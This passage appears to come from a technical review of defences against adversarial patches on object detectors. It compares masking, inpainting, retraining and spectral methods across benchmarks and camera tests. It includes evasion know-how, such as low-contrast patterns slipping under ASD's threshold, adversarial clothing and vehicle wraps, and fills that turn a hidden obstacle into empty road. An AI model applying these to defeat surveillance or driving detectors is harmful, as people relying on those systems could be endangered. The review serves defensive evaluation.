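Once a defence has a mask, it must replace the patch before the image goes to the detector. Any replacement without the adversarial pattern will remove the patch's influence. The defence can also try to recover what the patch covered, but this is much harder because the camera never recorded it.

Removing the patch's influence is often enough for a detector. Its training photographs include many people standing behind cars, desks and other people, so it can recognise someone from the parts still in view. As the NutNet tests showed, a plain grey fill can remove nearly all of the adversarial effect. An appearing attack hides no object that needs recovering. Zheng and colleagues took photographs without people and added patches that imitate a person. PAD and NutNet, both designed to fill with a plain colour, cut AP for the false person to zero on all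 six detectors tested.

Recovery matters more when the patch covers much of the object. In the drone tests, even plain grey patches hid about half of the vehicles, so a defence that turned every adversarial patch into a grey one would still leave them undetected.

### How the fills work

| Fill | What it takes in | How it fills the mask | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or grey | The mask | Gives every pixel the same value | Leaves a hard-edged shape |
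| Coherence transport (Jedi) | The mask and nearby pixels | Works inwards from the edge, averaging known pixels | Can't rebuild a missing object |
| LaMa (APEX) | The mask and the whole image | A pretrained network continues the surrounding structure and texture | About 3 seconds per image in APEX |
| Diffusion (DIFFender, DisPatch) | The mask, the image and sometimes a text prompt | A pretrained generator turns noise into content step by step | Repeated network runs, and a higher risk of invented content |

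Coherence transport gives more weight to known pixels that lie along the direction of nearby edges, so a line that enters the mask tends to continue across it. This works well for a scratch on a photograph, but it mostly produces smears when the mask covers a whole torso.

LaMa can use more distant parts of the picture. Its layers describe the image partly as a sum of wave patterns that each span the whole frame, so it can continue a railing or a tiled wall behind the mask. Wang and colleagues chose LaMa because, once the mask is known, the remaining task is the fairly narrow one of joining up structure and texture. They argue that diffusion models and other generators add an unnecessary "semantic hallucination risk" and take longer.

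The argument about time is weaker than the one about invented content. Wang and colleagues attribute 30.4% of APEX's running time to LaMa, but their timings with and without the fill differ by 35% to 48% of the total. A diffusion fill is also not always slower than LaMa, since DisPatch's entire process takes about a third of a second, though on a different graphics card.

### Whether a better picture improves detection

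Zheng and colleagues tried black, grey and inpainted fills with nine defences. Black did better than grey, and inpainting gave mixed results. The choice of fill mattered much less than the choice of defence, so they consider slow, accurate restoration unnecessary. However, they measured only the detection of people, so they would have missed any cases where a black rectangle made the detector report some other object, which Ma and colleagues sometimes saw with PAD.

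Wang and colleagues also measured how closely the repaired image matches the original, using two standard scores. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures the difference between matching pixels. With pixel values from 0 to 1, it is

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 / MSE)

where MSE is the mean squared difference. An MSE of 0.01 gives 20 decibels and an MSE of 0.001 gives 30, so higher is better. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows x and y of the two images:

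SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

Here μ is a window's mean, σ² its variance and σₓᵧ the covariance of the two windows, while c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1. A flat grey fill scores close to 0 against a textured shirt, even if their mean brightness is the same, because the fill has no variation to match the shirt's texture.

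APEX widens its mask slightly before filling it. Without this expansion, PSNR fell from 24.67 to 23.19 and SSIM from 0.9624 to 0.9184. The drop in PSNR corresponds to a 41% increase in mean squared error, but detection mAP fell by only 1.39 points for conventional patches, 1.95 for naturalistic and 0.98 for infrared. Some of that loss may come from patch pixels left around the edge of the mask, so the test doesn't show how much a more realistic fill helps by itself.

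A PSNR of 24.67 is also consistent with a poor reconstruction. It corresponds to an MSE of 0.0034 over the whole image. If all the error were in a fill covering 4% of the image, the MSE there would be 0.085, a typical error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Masks that are too small or too large

In the corridor example, the patch at 3 m is 93 pixels wide, and its wearer's box is 167 pixels wide and 567 high. A mask that falls 10 pixels short on every side leaves 38% of the patch in the image as a frame around the fill, which may be enough for the attack to work.

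If the mask extends 50 pixels too far on every side, it is 193 pixels wide, which is wider than the person's box. With the patch centred 1.25 m above the ground, the mask covers the wearer roughly from the waist to the chin, removing the adversarial pattern but also most of the evidence that a person is there.

A mask that is too small does more harm with inpainting than with a black fill, because inpainting uses the pixels at the mask's edge to fill the hole. Suppose a row of background pixels of value 100 ends in one leftover patch pixel of value 250. A fill that averages the three nearest known pixels gives the first masked pixel a value of 150 and then uses that result to give the next one 167. If the mask also covered the leftover pixel, both values would be 100. A black fill would leave the leftover pixel in place but wouldn't spread it.

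Widening the mask guards against this, but a margin fixed in pixels enlarges the area to remove proportionally more at greater distances. Adding 10 pixels to each side enlarges it by 15% at 1 m, 47% at 3 m and 170% at 9 m. Wang and colleagues describe their expansion only as a 1% dilation. The margin shrinks with the person if that means 1% of each crop, but not if it means 1% of the frame.

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* reports that, on high-resolution driving images, PAD often masks only a small part of the patch, or masks buildings behind pedestrians instead. PAD lowered the attack success rate from 23.3% to 18.0% on INRIA, but the rate rose on two of the four driving datasets, from 38.4% to 50.7% and from 43.1% to 48.4%.

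Excessive masking also hurt PAD in Wang and colleagues' physical test. With YOLOv3 and the patch 3 m away, the attack success rate was 11.2% with PAD and 2.1% with Jedi, although PAD had located the same type of patch more reliably in digital images. Wang and colleagues attribute PAD's higher rate to masks that covered parts of the body. The fill may also have contributed, since PAD paints masked areas black, whereas Jedi inpaints them.

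Clean images give the most direct measure of how much unnecessary masks reduce accuracy. Zheng and colleagues measured an average AP of 92.7% for people across 11 detectors without any defence. SAC left this unchanged, while AP fell to 91.4% with PAD, 89.4% with NutNet, 87.9% with Jedi and 86.6% with DIFFender. DIFFender had the largest loss of the nine defences despite its realistic fill, although Zheng and colleagues had to rebuild parts of it because the published code was incomplete.

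### When the fill invents content

Inpainted content looks like part of the photograph, whereas a black rectangle is obviously missing data. If a patch covers someone's chest and right hand, a diffusion model might draw an empty hand, and a person who later views the repaired frame as evidence couldn't tell that the camera never recorded the hand. An operator can avoid this by keeping the original frame and the mask, and using the repaired image only as input to the detector.

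A vehicle may act on the repaired image before anyone can check it. If a patch covers most of the visible side of a cardboard box on the road, the mask is surrounded mainly by asphalt, so the most plausible fill is more asphalt. The detector then finds a clear road, which is the result the hiding attack was meant to produce. A black fill would leave a visible shape, and the driving software could treat the masked area as unknown instead of empty.

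LaMa can also make this mistake, because it too continues whatever surrounds the mask. PSNR and SSIM would barely drop if a small or distant object were lost, because it occupies few pixels.

### Patterns that cover most of an object

Some attackers cover a whole outfit with an adversarial pattern instead of adding a patch to it. AdvTexture repeats its pattern across the clothes, so that part of it faces the camera from any direction. AdvCaT does the same with patterns that resemble camouflage.

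Adversarial clothing breaks the assumption that enough of the object will remain after masking. If clothing makes up 80% of the wearer's pixels in the corridor at 3 m, it fills about 48% of the person's bounding box. APEX can match a single region of at most about 21% of a crop, and Wang and colleagues exclude patches that hide the whole object. Even a perfect mask would leave little more than the head, hands and shoes. A black fill might preserve a recognisable silhouette, but a fill that continues the background would remove it.

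Results on these patterns differ greatly depending on whether the attacker knows the defence. *PBCAT* reports AP for rendered people when the attacker optimises the clothing against the defended detector. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) also tests on 192 frames per attack from videos of people wearing real printed clothing designed to fool an undefended detector. All figures are for Faster R-CNN.

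| Defence | AdvTexture, defence known | AdvCaT, defence known | AdvTexture, filmed | AdvCaT, filmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 5.9% |
| LGS | 3.9% | 4.3% | 0.4% | 98.8% |
| SAC | 0.3% | 0.6% | 60.8% | 5.9% |
| Jedi | 2.3% | 0.7% | 80.4% | 92.9% |
| NAPGuard | 2.2% | 0.4% | 13.0% | 4.6% |

Jedi's results on the filmed clothing show that full coverage doesn't always defeat a defence that cleans the image. Disrupting part of a pattern may be enough if the pattern was designed without the defence in mind. But LGS and SAC each worked on only one of the two patterns, and all four defences failed once the attacker took them into account.

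A vehicle wrap raises the same difficulty, because masking it would remove most of the car. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) describes a demonstration at the Def Con security conference in August 2026. Bill Swearingen and the media company Donut Media covered a Toyota Yaris with a generated pattern and drove it past a camera made by Flock, whose software identifies vehicles. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen said. He also claims that his patterns can defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms he tested.

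These are Swearingen's own claims. According to the Czech news report *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* (Centrum.cz), the public evidence at that point was one test on one camera, with no independent audit or raw logs. By the project's own account, no single pattern reliably fooled all 11 models.

### PBCAT: retraining the detector

PBCAT avoids masks and fills by training the detector to find people despite the pattern. For each training image, it does the following:

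1. It chooses a random patch location inside an object's box. A fixed location would let the detector work out the box from the patch. Each box has a 50% chance of receiving a patch.
2. It divides the patch into 64 cells and keeps the 32 where small changes affect the detector's error most.
3. It adds a strong adversarial pattern to those cells and a much fainter one to the whole image, changing pixel values by at most 64 and 4 out of 255 respectively.
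4. It updates the detector to reduce its error on the result.

The faint pattern doesn't hide the object during training, but it still prepares the detector for attacks that cover a large area. Enlarging the strong patches instead doesn't work. In a version with 16 cells, doubling their width lowered AP against AdvTexture from 50.8% to 24.6%.

With Faster R-CNN, PBCAT reached 60.2% AP against the clothing pattern AdvTexture and 56.4% against another, AdvCaT, even though the attacker had full access to the retrained detector. (The ablation gives 63.3% for AdvTexture, apparently for the same model.) AP on clean INRIA images fell only from 96.2% to 95.4%. With the strong patches alone, AP was 1.6% against AdvTexture and 0.8% against AdvCaT, so most of the protection comes from the other parts of the method.

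The gains vary between detectors. DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, reached 56.8% against AdvCaT but only 16.8% against AdvTexture. FCOS, a single-stage detector, did worse against AdvCaT (26.0%) than against AdvTexture (55.1%).

### Spectral decomposition

Zhang and colleagues' Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD) fills the masked region by blurring the original pixels. This keeps broad colours and shapes, so masking the wrong region should do less damage than if it were filled with black.

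ASD finds the mask with a wavelet transform, which separates an image into detail at several scales. For each block of 2 by 2 grey pixels, with a and b above c and d, it calculates three differences:

(b + d − a − c)/2, (c + d − a − b)/2 and (a + d − b − c)/2

The square root of the sum of their squares is the block's detail score. A uniform block scores 0, while a chequered block with values 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 scores 0.6. ASD averages neighbouring scores and masks areas where the average is above 0.17. It then repeats the process on half-size versions of the image, doubling the threshold each time, and combines the masks.

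At coarse scales, ASD can treat the outline of a distant person as suspicious detail and may then blur the whole person. In tests with a single mask, AP was 81.5% when ASD used two scales and 59.0% when it used five. The full defence therefore runs the detector on the original image and on three masked versions, which use one, two and three scales respectively, and merges the boxes. This raised AP to 88.0% and increased the time per image from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds.

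An attacker can evade the mask with a low-contrast pattern. If all the pattern's values lie between 0.415 and 0.585, even a chequered block scores only 0.17, which doesn't exceed the threshold. Zhang and colleagues therefore pair ASD with a detector that two of them had trained in earlier work to resist faint adversarial changes. ASD itself needs no retraining, but its best results depend on this retrained detector.

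The table compares AP for detecting people under attacks adapted to each defence. AdvPatch is a conventional patch. The PBCAT row comes from the PBCAT paper, which shares four authors with Zhang and colleagues' paper and uses the same three attacks.

| Faster R-CNN with | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 37.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| ASD, ordinary detector | 58.8% | 15.9% | 4.7% |
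| Retrained detector only | 55.5% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| ASD and retrained detector | 88.0% | 70.1% | 54.6% |
| PBCAT | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

Retraining works better than masking against the clothing patterns, and ASD adds much more protection against AdvTexture than against the lower-contrast camouflage. In practice, ASD is useful only against attacks that hide objects, because of how it merges results from four versions of the image. One version is the untouched image, so a false object created by a patch can remain in the final output.

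## How the defences compare across distance, angle, size and speed

Each group tests its defence on its own choice of photographs, patches and detectors, so scores are hard to compare between groups. Zheng and colleagues ran 11 defences on the same material. Nine look for the patch, and the other two, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, are certified. Most of their benchmark uses digital patches on small photographs. Tests with printed patches and real cameras give a partly different ranking.

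### The APDE benchmark

The benchmark's dataset, APDE (Adversarial Patch Defense Evaluation), uses 94 patches from 13 attack methods. Eight of the methods supply one patch for each of 11 detectors, and the other five supply six patches between them. Zheng and colleagues pasted each patch into 1,000 photographs from INRIA and COCO, producing 94,000 images of 416 by 416 pixels. In the images for hiding attacks, every labelled person has a patch. Each patch targets the detector under test, but in the main comparison the patches are not adapted to the defence.

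The table gives AP for people under hiding attacks. "Worst attack" is each detector's lowest AP across attacks, averaged over the 11 detectors. "Lowest result" is the lowest AP for any combination of attack and detector.

| Defence | Mean AP | Worst attack | Lowest result | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.5% | 69.3% | 55.8% | 0.07 s |
| PAD | 76.1% | 66.1% | 41.0% | about 30 s |
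| NAPGuard | 75.9% | 64.7% | 46.9% | 0.46 s |
| LGS | 71.6% | 51.2% | 29.6% | 0.83 s |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.1% | 48.2% | 26.6% | 0.06 s |
| SAC | 60.9% | 41.5% | 20.6% | 0.04 s |
| Jedi | 58.9% | 48.4% | 19.0% | 3.4 s |
| Z-Mask | 56.7% | 36.6% | 6.4% | 0.42 s |
| DIFFender | 56.2% | 40.8% | 12.0% | 12.2 s |

The first three defences have nearly the same mean AP, but NutNet holds up better against the worst attacks and runs about 400 times as fast as PAD. LGS's score is for a modified version, in which Zheng and colleagues replaced its usual darkening with the same kind of fill that the other defences use.

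Zheng and colleagues report an AP of 30.7% without any defence, which would mean that NutNet adds 46 points, but the 30.7% is probably not comparable with the means in the table. They publish separate results for five of the eight attacks that cover every detector, and AP without a defence averages 51.9% over those five. Even if the other three attacks had cut AP to zero, the average over all eight would still be 32.4%. The 30.7% makes more sense as a worst case, comparable with NutNet's 69.3% in the second column. Over the five attacks with separate results, NutNet raises AP by about 25 points on average and SAC by about 9.

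Averages over detectors also hide some failures. Without a defence, YOLOv7 resisted the patches best, with an AP of 65.1%. PAD and NAPGuard raised this to 76.0% and 77.7%, but NutNet, despite its good overall score, lowered it to 63.7%, and DIFFender lowered it to 56.5%. NutNet seems to suit YOLOv7 badly, because it lowered the detector's AP on clean images by 8.4 points, compared with an average of 3.3 points across detectors.

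### Why accurate masks did not predict protection

NAPGuard produced the most accurate masks in the benchmark, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, whose masks were only average. The results for T-SEA, a conventional patch, help explain this. The table gives the overlap (IoU) between mask and patch, pooled over all images, and the AP each defence restored.

| Defence | IoU of masks | Gain in AP |
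|---|---|---|
| NAPGuard | 77.2% | 42.6 points |
| PAD | 23.9% | 37.0 points |
| Ad-YOLO | 22.4% | 19.7 points |
| SAC | 21.2% | 12.2 points |
| NutNet | 18.1% | 31.5 points |
| DIFFender | 8.4% | 11.0 points |

PAD, Ad-YOLO, SAC and NutNet all have an IoU of about 20%, yet their gains range from 12 to 37 points. A mask can have a low IoU because it is too small or too large. For a patch of 40 by 40 pixels (1,600 in total), a mask of 320 pixels that lies entirely inside the patch has an IoU of 0.2 and leaves 80% of the pattern in the picture. A mask of 8,000 pixels that contains the whole patch has the same IoU but removes the pattern completely.

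The second mistake does less damage if the extra 6,400 pixels cover a wall rather than the person. IoU is the same in both cases because it doesn't take into account where the objects are. Zheng and colleagues found that SAC's masks tend to be small and stay within the patch, while PAD's tend to include background. This fits their results on T-SEA, where PAD's masks protected the detector three times as well as SAC's.

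Comparing the two versions of IoU described in the first section may help distinguish these two behaviours. Suppose a defence masks a 1,600-pixel patch perfectly in one image, and in a second image masks a patch of the same size plus 14,400 pixels of background. The IoU is 1 for the first image and 0.1 for the second, so the average is 0.55. Pooling the pixels gives 3,200/17,600, or 0.18, because the second mask contributes most of the pixels. A pooled score well below the average is therefore a sign of excessive masking.

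However, the sign is not reliable, because a pooled score also rises when a defence finds large patches and misses small ones, and this can outweigh the effect of excessive masking. NutNet's pooled score is higher than its average, which should mean that it rarely masks background, but Zheng and colleagues list it among the defences that mistake background for a patch, and its losses on clean images support that.

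### Patch size, shape and number

As patches grew, the defences located them more accurately but restored detection less well. A larger patch is easier to find, but it is also a stronger attack and hides more of the person even after the defence removes it. Results for "large patches" are weak evidence of performance at close range unless the patch stays the same size relative to the person, as it does when someone walks towards the camera.

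To test shape, Zheng and colleagues used patches from five attacks. These are the AP values with each defence in place:

| Defence | Square | Rectangle | Circle | Dog outline | Cartoon outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 81.9% | 64.1% | 83.1% | 82.8% | 83.4% |
| PAD | 79.9% | 59.0% | 78.6% | 84.2% | 85.3% |
| NAPGuard | 78.5% | 52.2% | 75.5% | 74.1% | 77.4% |
| Z-Mask | 73.4% | 42.1% | 70.5% | 70.1% | 64.2% |
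| LGS | 67.3% | 30.6% | 56.3% | 71.6% | 65.7% |
| Ad-YOLO | 67.2% | 18.3% | 61.4% | 69.4% | 64.5% |
| Jedi | 63.0% | 35.2% | 69.2% | 67.2% | 64.4% |
| DIFFender | 57.4% | 27.4% | 62.7% | 67.3% | 61.0% |
| SAC | 48.9% | 4.2% | 40.4% | 52.4% | 54.2% |

(The caption in the original states that lower is better, which contradicts the conclusions drawn from the table and must be a slip.)

All nine defences did worst on the rectangular patch, AdvCloak, probably because it is a stronger attack than the other four rather than because of its shape. A fair test of shape would cut several outlines of equal area from the same pattern and report the AP for each without a defence. Until someone does that, the safest conclusion is that PAD and NutNet don't depend on a square outline. The test has no separate results for tilted patches.

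Zheng and colleagues placed one, two or three T-SEA patches in each image. As the number of patches rose from one to three, YOLOv3's AP fell from 32.2% to 27.1% without a defence, from 87.4% to 82.1% with NutNet, from 87.4% to 83.1% with NAPGuard and from 86.6% to 81.3% with PAD. The defended detectors lost about as much AP as the undefended one, which suggests that these defences work about as well against two or three patches as against one, though a camera watching a crowd could capture more than three.

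### How much a defence can recover from naturalistic patches

Most defences barely raised AP against the two naturalistic attacks, GNAP and DM-NAP. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to how much such patches differ from one another and from conventional ones, but the attacks are also weak. Undefended detectors still had an AP above 70% under these attacks and 92.7% on clean images, so a perfect defence could have raised AP by only about 20 points, compared with 56 under T-SEA.

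A fairer measure is the share of the lost AP that a defence recovers:

recovery = (AP with defence − AP without) / (AP on clean images − AP without)

The table applies this formula to the published averages.

| Defence | T-SEA | TC-EGA | AdvPatch | GNAP (naturalistic) | DM-NAP (naturalistic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAD | 66% | 59% | 59% | 50% | 62% |
| NutNet | 56% | 74% | 65% | 37% | 47% |
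| NAPGuard | 76% | 49% | 69% | 40% | 13% |
| Ad-YOLO | 35% | 41% | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| SAC | 22% | 30% | 31% | 0% | 1% |
| DIFFender | 20% | 32% | 30% | −31% | 4% |

PAD recovers almost as large a share of the lost AP from naturalistic patches as from conventional ones, so its gains in points are small mainly because there is little AP to recover. NutNet does somewhat worse on naturalistic patches, partly because it lowers AP on clean images, which matters more when the attack is weak. SAC and Ad-YOLO recover almost nothing, and the scale can't explain that.

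The explanation therefore holds for defences that learned from examples of patches, but not for naturalistic patches in general. The mask scores also support this, since NutNet located the dog picture (GNAP, 38.9% IoU) more accurately than the conventional patch (T-SEA, 18.1% IoU).

Zheng and colleagues also measured how far each kind of patch lies from clean images, using the Fréchet Inception Distance as they did to compare patches with each other. For patches made against Faster R-CNN, the distance was 159 for GNAP and 156 for DM-NAP, compared with 91 to 127 for the conventional attacks. By this measure, the patches that look natural to a person are less like clean images than the conventional ones are. NutNet learned from clean images, so there is no particular reason to expect it to miss the natural-looking patches.

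### People who are not there

PAD and NutNet completely stopped the benchmark's appearing attack, but the other defences did less well. On YOLOv2, the attack's original target, AP for the false person (lower is better) was 35.4% without a defence, 1.0% with NAPGuard, 3.1% with LGS, 18.2% with SAC and 19.3% with Jedi.

In Zheng and colleagues' table, DIFFender, Z-Mask and SAC all made matters worse on the SSD detector, although they write that only Ad-YOLO did so. AP for the false person rose from 3.0% to 12.6% with DIFFender, 12.0% with Z-Mask and 7.0% with SAC. The attack hardly worked on SSD to begin with, so a partial repair may have left shapes that the detector took for people.

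### Distance, angle and light

For their physical test, Zheng and colleagues printed 30 patches and photographed them with an iPhone 16 Pro at 3, 6 and 9 m, under five light levels and at angles from −90° to 90°. This produced 540 frames, an average of 18 per patch, which is few for so many combinations of distance, light and angle.

The attacks weakened with distance, and AP rose from 60% at the near end of the range to 85% at 9 m. Brighter light also weakened them. All the defences did worst when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera directly, where AP was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles.

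Less of the patch is visible from the side, so better detection there does not show that the defences work from the side and fail head-on. A patch seen at 60 degrees appears half its full width, and at 90 degrees a patch on someone's chest is out of sight. With hardly any patch visible, the detector finds the person whatever the defence does.

Suppose AP is 95% on clean images, and a defence raises AP under attack from 35% to 65% head-on and from 85% to 88% at 60 degrees (all these values are invented). Defended AP is 23 points higher at 60 degrees, but the defence is more effective head-on, where it restores 30 of the 60 points lost to the patch (50%), compared with 3 of 10 (30%) at 60 degrees.

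Distance raises the same difficulty, because high AP at 9 m doesn't show whether a defence found a small patch or missed it harmlessly. According to the calculations in earlier sections, small patches escape several defences at long range. For example, PAD's clean-up step erases a 28 cm patch beyond about 10 m. Missing a patch may do little harm if the attack has faded by then, but it may do a lot if the attacker designed the patch to work at long range.

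Zheng and colleagues report that defences which did well on digital patches generally did well on printed ones too. The exception was PAD, which fell behind many other defences on printed patches because it often misidentified people as patches and masked them.

### Two camera tests that disagree with PAD's own

Wang and colleagues also found that PAD masked people. They printed one design, AdvPatch, at 28 by 28 cm, the size used in the corridor example, and filmed it with a handheld camera at 1 m and 3 m. The table shows the attack success rate, averaged here over their five detectors.

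| Defence | 1 m | 3 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 21.3% |
| SAC | 26.7% | 21.3% |
| LGS | 17.6% | 14.9% |
| PAD | 12.6% | 9.7% |
| Jedi | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| APEX | 2.8% | 1.2% |

APEX and Jedi are nearly equal, and with Faster R-CNN at 3 m Jedi was slightly ahead (0.94% to 0.96%). This is surprising because in the same group's digital tests Jedi located 48% of AdvPatch patches and APEX located 82%. Jing and colleagues found that Jedi failed to locate the printed patches in APRICOT but still lowered the attack success rate, which they attribute to the resizing that Jedi's autoencoder requires. If resizing alone disrupts a printed patch, resizing may also explain part of Jedi's score in the corridor.

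SAC had no effect, with rates that match the undefended ones to two decimal places on every detector at both distances. It probably masked nothing important. This result suggests why Liu and colleagues needed a separately trained segmenter for printed patches.

The test is narrow. The attack worked in fewer than 30% of frames before any defence, and only two people wore the patches. The video supplied 20 frames per second, so neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Three metres is also well short of the distances at which a 28 cm patch becomes too small for PAD or for NutNet's blocks.

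Wang and colleagues tested only APEX under different lighting and clothing, using YOLOv3 at 3 m. The attack success rate was 1.9% in a hallway at 200 lux, 2.0% in a laboratory at 500 lux, 4.0% on a balcony at 1,000 lux and 3.2% outdoors at 10,000 lux. Without the undefended rate for each place, we can't tell whether the attack grew stronger or the defence weaker. With black, striped and checked clothing, the rates were 4.0%, 6.3% and 7.0%. They describe the effect of clothing as limited, but the rate with a checked shirt was more than three times the 1.9% measured with the plain white shirt used in the main test.

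PAD did much better in the physical test by Jing and colleagues. They printed nine patches, filmed people holding them in five indoor and outdoor scenes, and used YOLOv8n as the detector. PAD had clearly better precision and recall than Jedi and SAC, and SAC's curve coincided with the undefended detector's. The groups agree about SAC but not about PAD.

The choice of frames probably explains part of the disagreement. Jing and colleagues selected 1,100 photographs in which the attacks succeeded relatively often, which understates the harm a defence does by masking people. Suppose a defence restores detection in 95% of the frames where the attack works, but makes the detector miss the person in 10% of the frames where it doesn't. If the attack works in 90% of frames, the share with a missed person falls from 90% to 5.5%. If the attack works in 25% of frames, as in Wang and colleagues' test,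 the share falls from 25% to 8.75%, and the defence itself causes 7.5 of those 8.75 points.

A security camera mostly films people who have no patch or whose patch isn't working at that moment, so the second case is closer to ordinary use.

### High-resolution images and driving

INRIA and COCO photographs are smaller on average than those in driving datasets. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* reports that pictures of people average 631 by 647 pixels in INRIA and 574 by 485 in COCO. In seven driving datasets, the averages range from 1,234 by 373 to 1,920 by 1,208 pixels, and pedestrians usually take up a much smaller part of the frame.

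PAD and NAPGuard weakened on driving images, as earlier sections described. PAD's settings cancel the advantage that more pixels should give in finding a distant patch. Its clean-up step scales with the image, so on a frame of 1,920 by 1,208 pixels it erases any hot area that can't hold a square about 45 pixels wide. A 28 cm patch is that large only when its wearer is about 275 pixels tall, almost a quarter of the frame's height. PAD also keeps the hottest 20% of the frame, which is over 460,000 pixels, and in a street scene most of those will belong to buildings, trees and signs.

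The same paper argues that the usual measures overstate the danger of patches on the road. AP and the usual attack success rate count a person as missed unless some box overlaps the true one by at least half. A patch that shrinks the box to the pedestrian's head and shoulders, or breaks it into several fragments, can therefore count as a successful attack, although a car would probably still brake.

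The scoring also affects how the defences compare. If a defence masks someone's torso, the detector may draw a box around only the head, which scores the same as no box. PAD's results could look less bad under a measure that gave credit for partial boxes.

The paper's alternative measure counts an image as a success for the attacker only if at least one person in it is touched by no box. The criterion for each person is stricter, but one missed person is enough. If an image shows three pedestrians and the detector misses each of them 20% of the time, independently, it misses at least one in 49% of images. The new measure can therefore exceed the old one. For one conventional patch, the new measure averaged 50.6% over the seven driving datasets and the old one 46.2%. The new measure can also understate the attacker's success, because in a crowd a neighbour's box may touch a person the detector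 has missed.

Tests on still photographs don't show the consequences of a missed detection. In a closed-loop driving test, the detector's output controls the car, and the car's movement determines what the camera records next. In one 2026 test of this kind, LGS cut the attack success rate from 92.9% to 64.3%, so the attack still succeeded in most attempts. These rates correspond to 13 and 9 out of 14, so the improvement may amount to only four runs.

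### Running time

The published times differ, sometimes by a factor of ten. The table gives seconds per image from the two groups that timed several defences. The ranges in the last column cover different detectors and datasets.

| Defence | Zheng and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.04 | 0.09–0.28 |
| LGS | 0.83 | 0.03–0.11 |
| Jedi | 3.4 | 2.0–3.4 |
| PAD | about 30 | 4.2–6.1 |
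| ObjectSeeker | not given | 1.7–4.5 |
| APEX | not given | 6.9–9.2 |

The cause of PAD's 30 seconds must be specific to PAD, such as the software version or whether the heat maps are computed on the graphics card. A slower computer can't explain it, because Jedi took about the same time in both studies, and neither can image size, because the benchmark's images are only 416 pixels wide. The discrepancy for LGS goes the other way, and the benchmark's modified fill may be responsible.

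PAD is too slow for live video by either figure. At 25 frames per second, a defence has 0.04 seconds to process each frame. SAC roughly meets this limit, while Ad-YOLO and NutNet could process about every second frame. In the time a defence takes to process one frame, a person walking at the pace used in the corridor example covers about 10 cm with NutNet, 4.5 m with Jedi and between 6 and 40 m with PAD.

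APEX is slower than PAD in Wang and colleagues' measurements. Searching for boxes takes only 6.7% of its running time, but adding that step to the localisation step raises the total by roughly 2 to 3 seconds, probably because APEX then analyses every crop separately. If so, APEX is slower when the picture contains more people.

Wang and colleagues cut the average time to 1.21 seconds per image by distributing images across eight graphics cards. Each image still takes about 7 seconds to process, in which time someone 9 m from the camera could walk past it. Parallel cards therefore help with a backlog of recorded footage, but the delay is too long for controlling a door lock.

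### ObjectSeeker's conflicting scores

ObjectSeeker's results differ between papers even more than the running times do. Zheng and colleagues found that it raised YOLOv3's AP from 32.2% to 69.2% against a single T-SEA patch. Wang and colleagues report a rise from 24.3% to 45.7% for the same attack and detector. Jing and colleagues found that it lowered YOLOv3's AP for 7 of 11 patches, in one case from 64.9% to 29.3%.

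The number of patches is the most likely explanation. ObjectSeeker assumes a single patch, whereas Jing and colleagues put one on nearly every visible pedestrian. Zheng and colleagues limited the number to one or two for the certified defences. A second patch lowered ObjectSeeker's AP by only 0.3 points, but they give no result for three and note that the computation it needs rises steeply with each additional patch. This suggests that for two patches they ran the more computationally demanding version, which combines pairs of masks.

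That explains a small benefit but not a loss, because ObjectSeeker keeps every box from the unmasked image. The loss probably comes from the boxes it adds. A detector that sees only half of a person tends to draw a box around that half. Any box that touches the person counts for ObjectSeeker's certificates, but for AP at the usual cutoff, a box with less than 50% overlap is a false detection. When there are many people in the picture, these partial boxes add up and lower precision.

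DetectorGuard's AP in the same benchmark was 68.5%, more than double the undefended figure. This score is harder to interpret because DetectorGuard was designed to raise an alarm and leave the detector's boxes unchanged. Zheng and colleagues may have given credit for correct alarms, in which case the score is not comparable with the others.

### Attackers who know the defence

All the comparisons so far use patches made without regard to the defence. Zheng and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks. For five of the defences, they repeated the attack used by the defence's developers, and they designed new attacks for the rest. PAD lost little of its protection. SAC was easy to bypass, and LGS was also among the weaker defences. Jedi and Z-Mask remained fairly effective, and DIFFender lost less protection than NutNet.

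Zheng and colleagues found that patches which suppress the properties Jedi and Z-Mask detect also become much less effective. This is real robustness, at least against the attacks they tried, because the attacker has to weaken the patch to hide it. More computing time wouldn't obviously remove that trade-off.

PAD's resistance is weaker evidence because its test was easier. An attacker normally improves a patch by following gradients, which indicate how a small change to each pixel would affect the result. The way PAD uses SAM blocks this calculation, so Zheng and colleagues had to attack it indirectly, whereas they could optimise directly against NAPGuard and Ad-YOLO. DIFFender adds random noise, which makes the gradients vary from run to run. The attacks on PAD and DIFFender may have failed because effective patches are hard to find, not because none exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a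 False Sense of Security*, a 2018 paper that Zheng and colleagues cite, is named after this problem.

DIFFender lost less than NutNet, but its mean AP against ordinary patches was already 20 points lower, so it had less protection to lose. Its smaller loss therefore doesn't make it a safer choice. NutNet's vulnerability is in some dispute, since the adaptive attack by Lin and colleagues did not defeat it.

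Wang and colleagues describe the extra computing time as an obstacle to attacking APEX. Each round of training took 18 seconds for their ordinary patch and 25 to 50 seconds for the adaptive ones. Over 500 rounds, that is two and a half hours for the ordinary patch and at most seven for an adaptive one, a small difference to an attacker who can reuse the same printed patch for months.

Patches with very faint patterns are a further difficulty, because most of these defences look for strong contrast, busy texture or unusual content.
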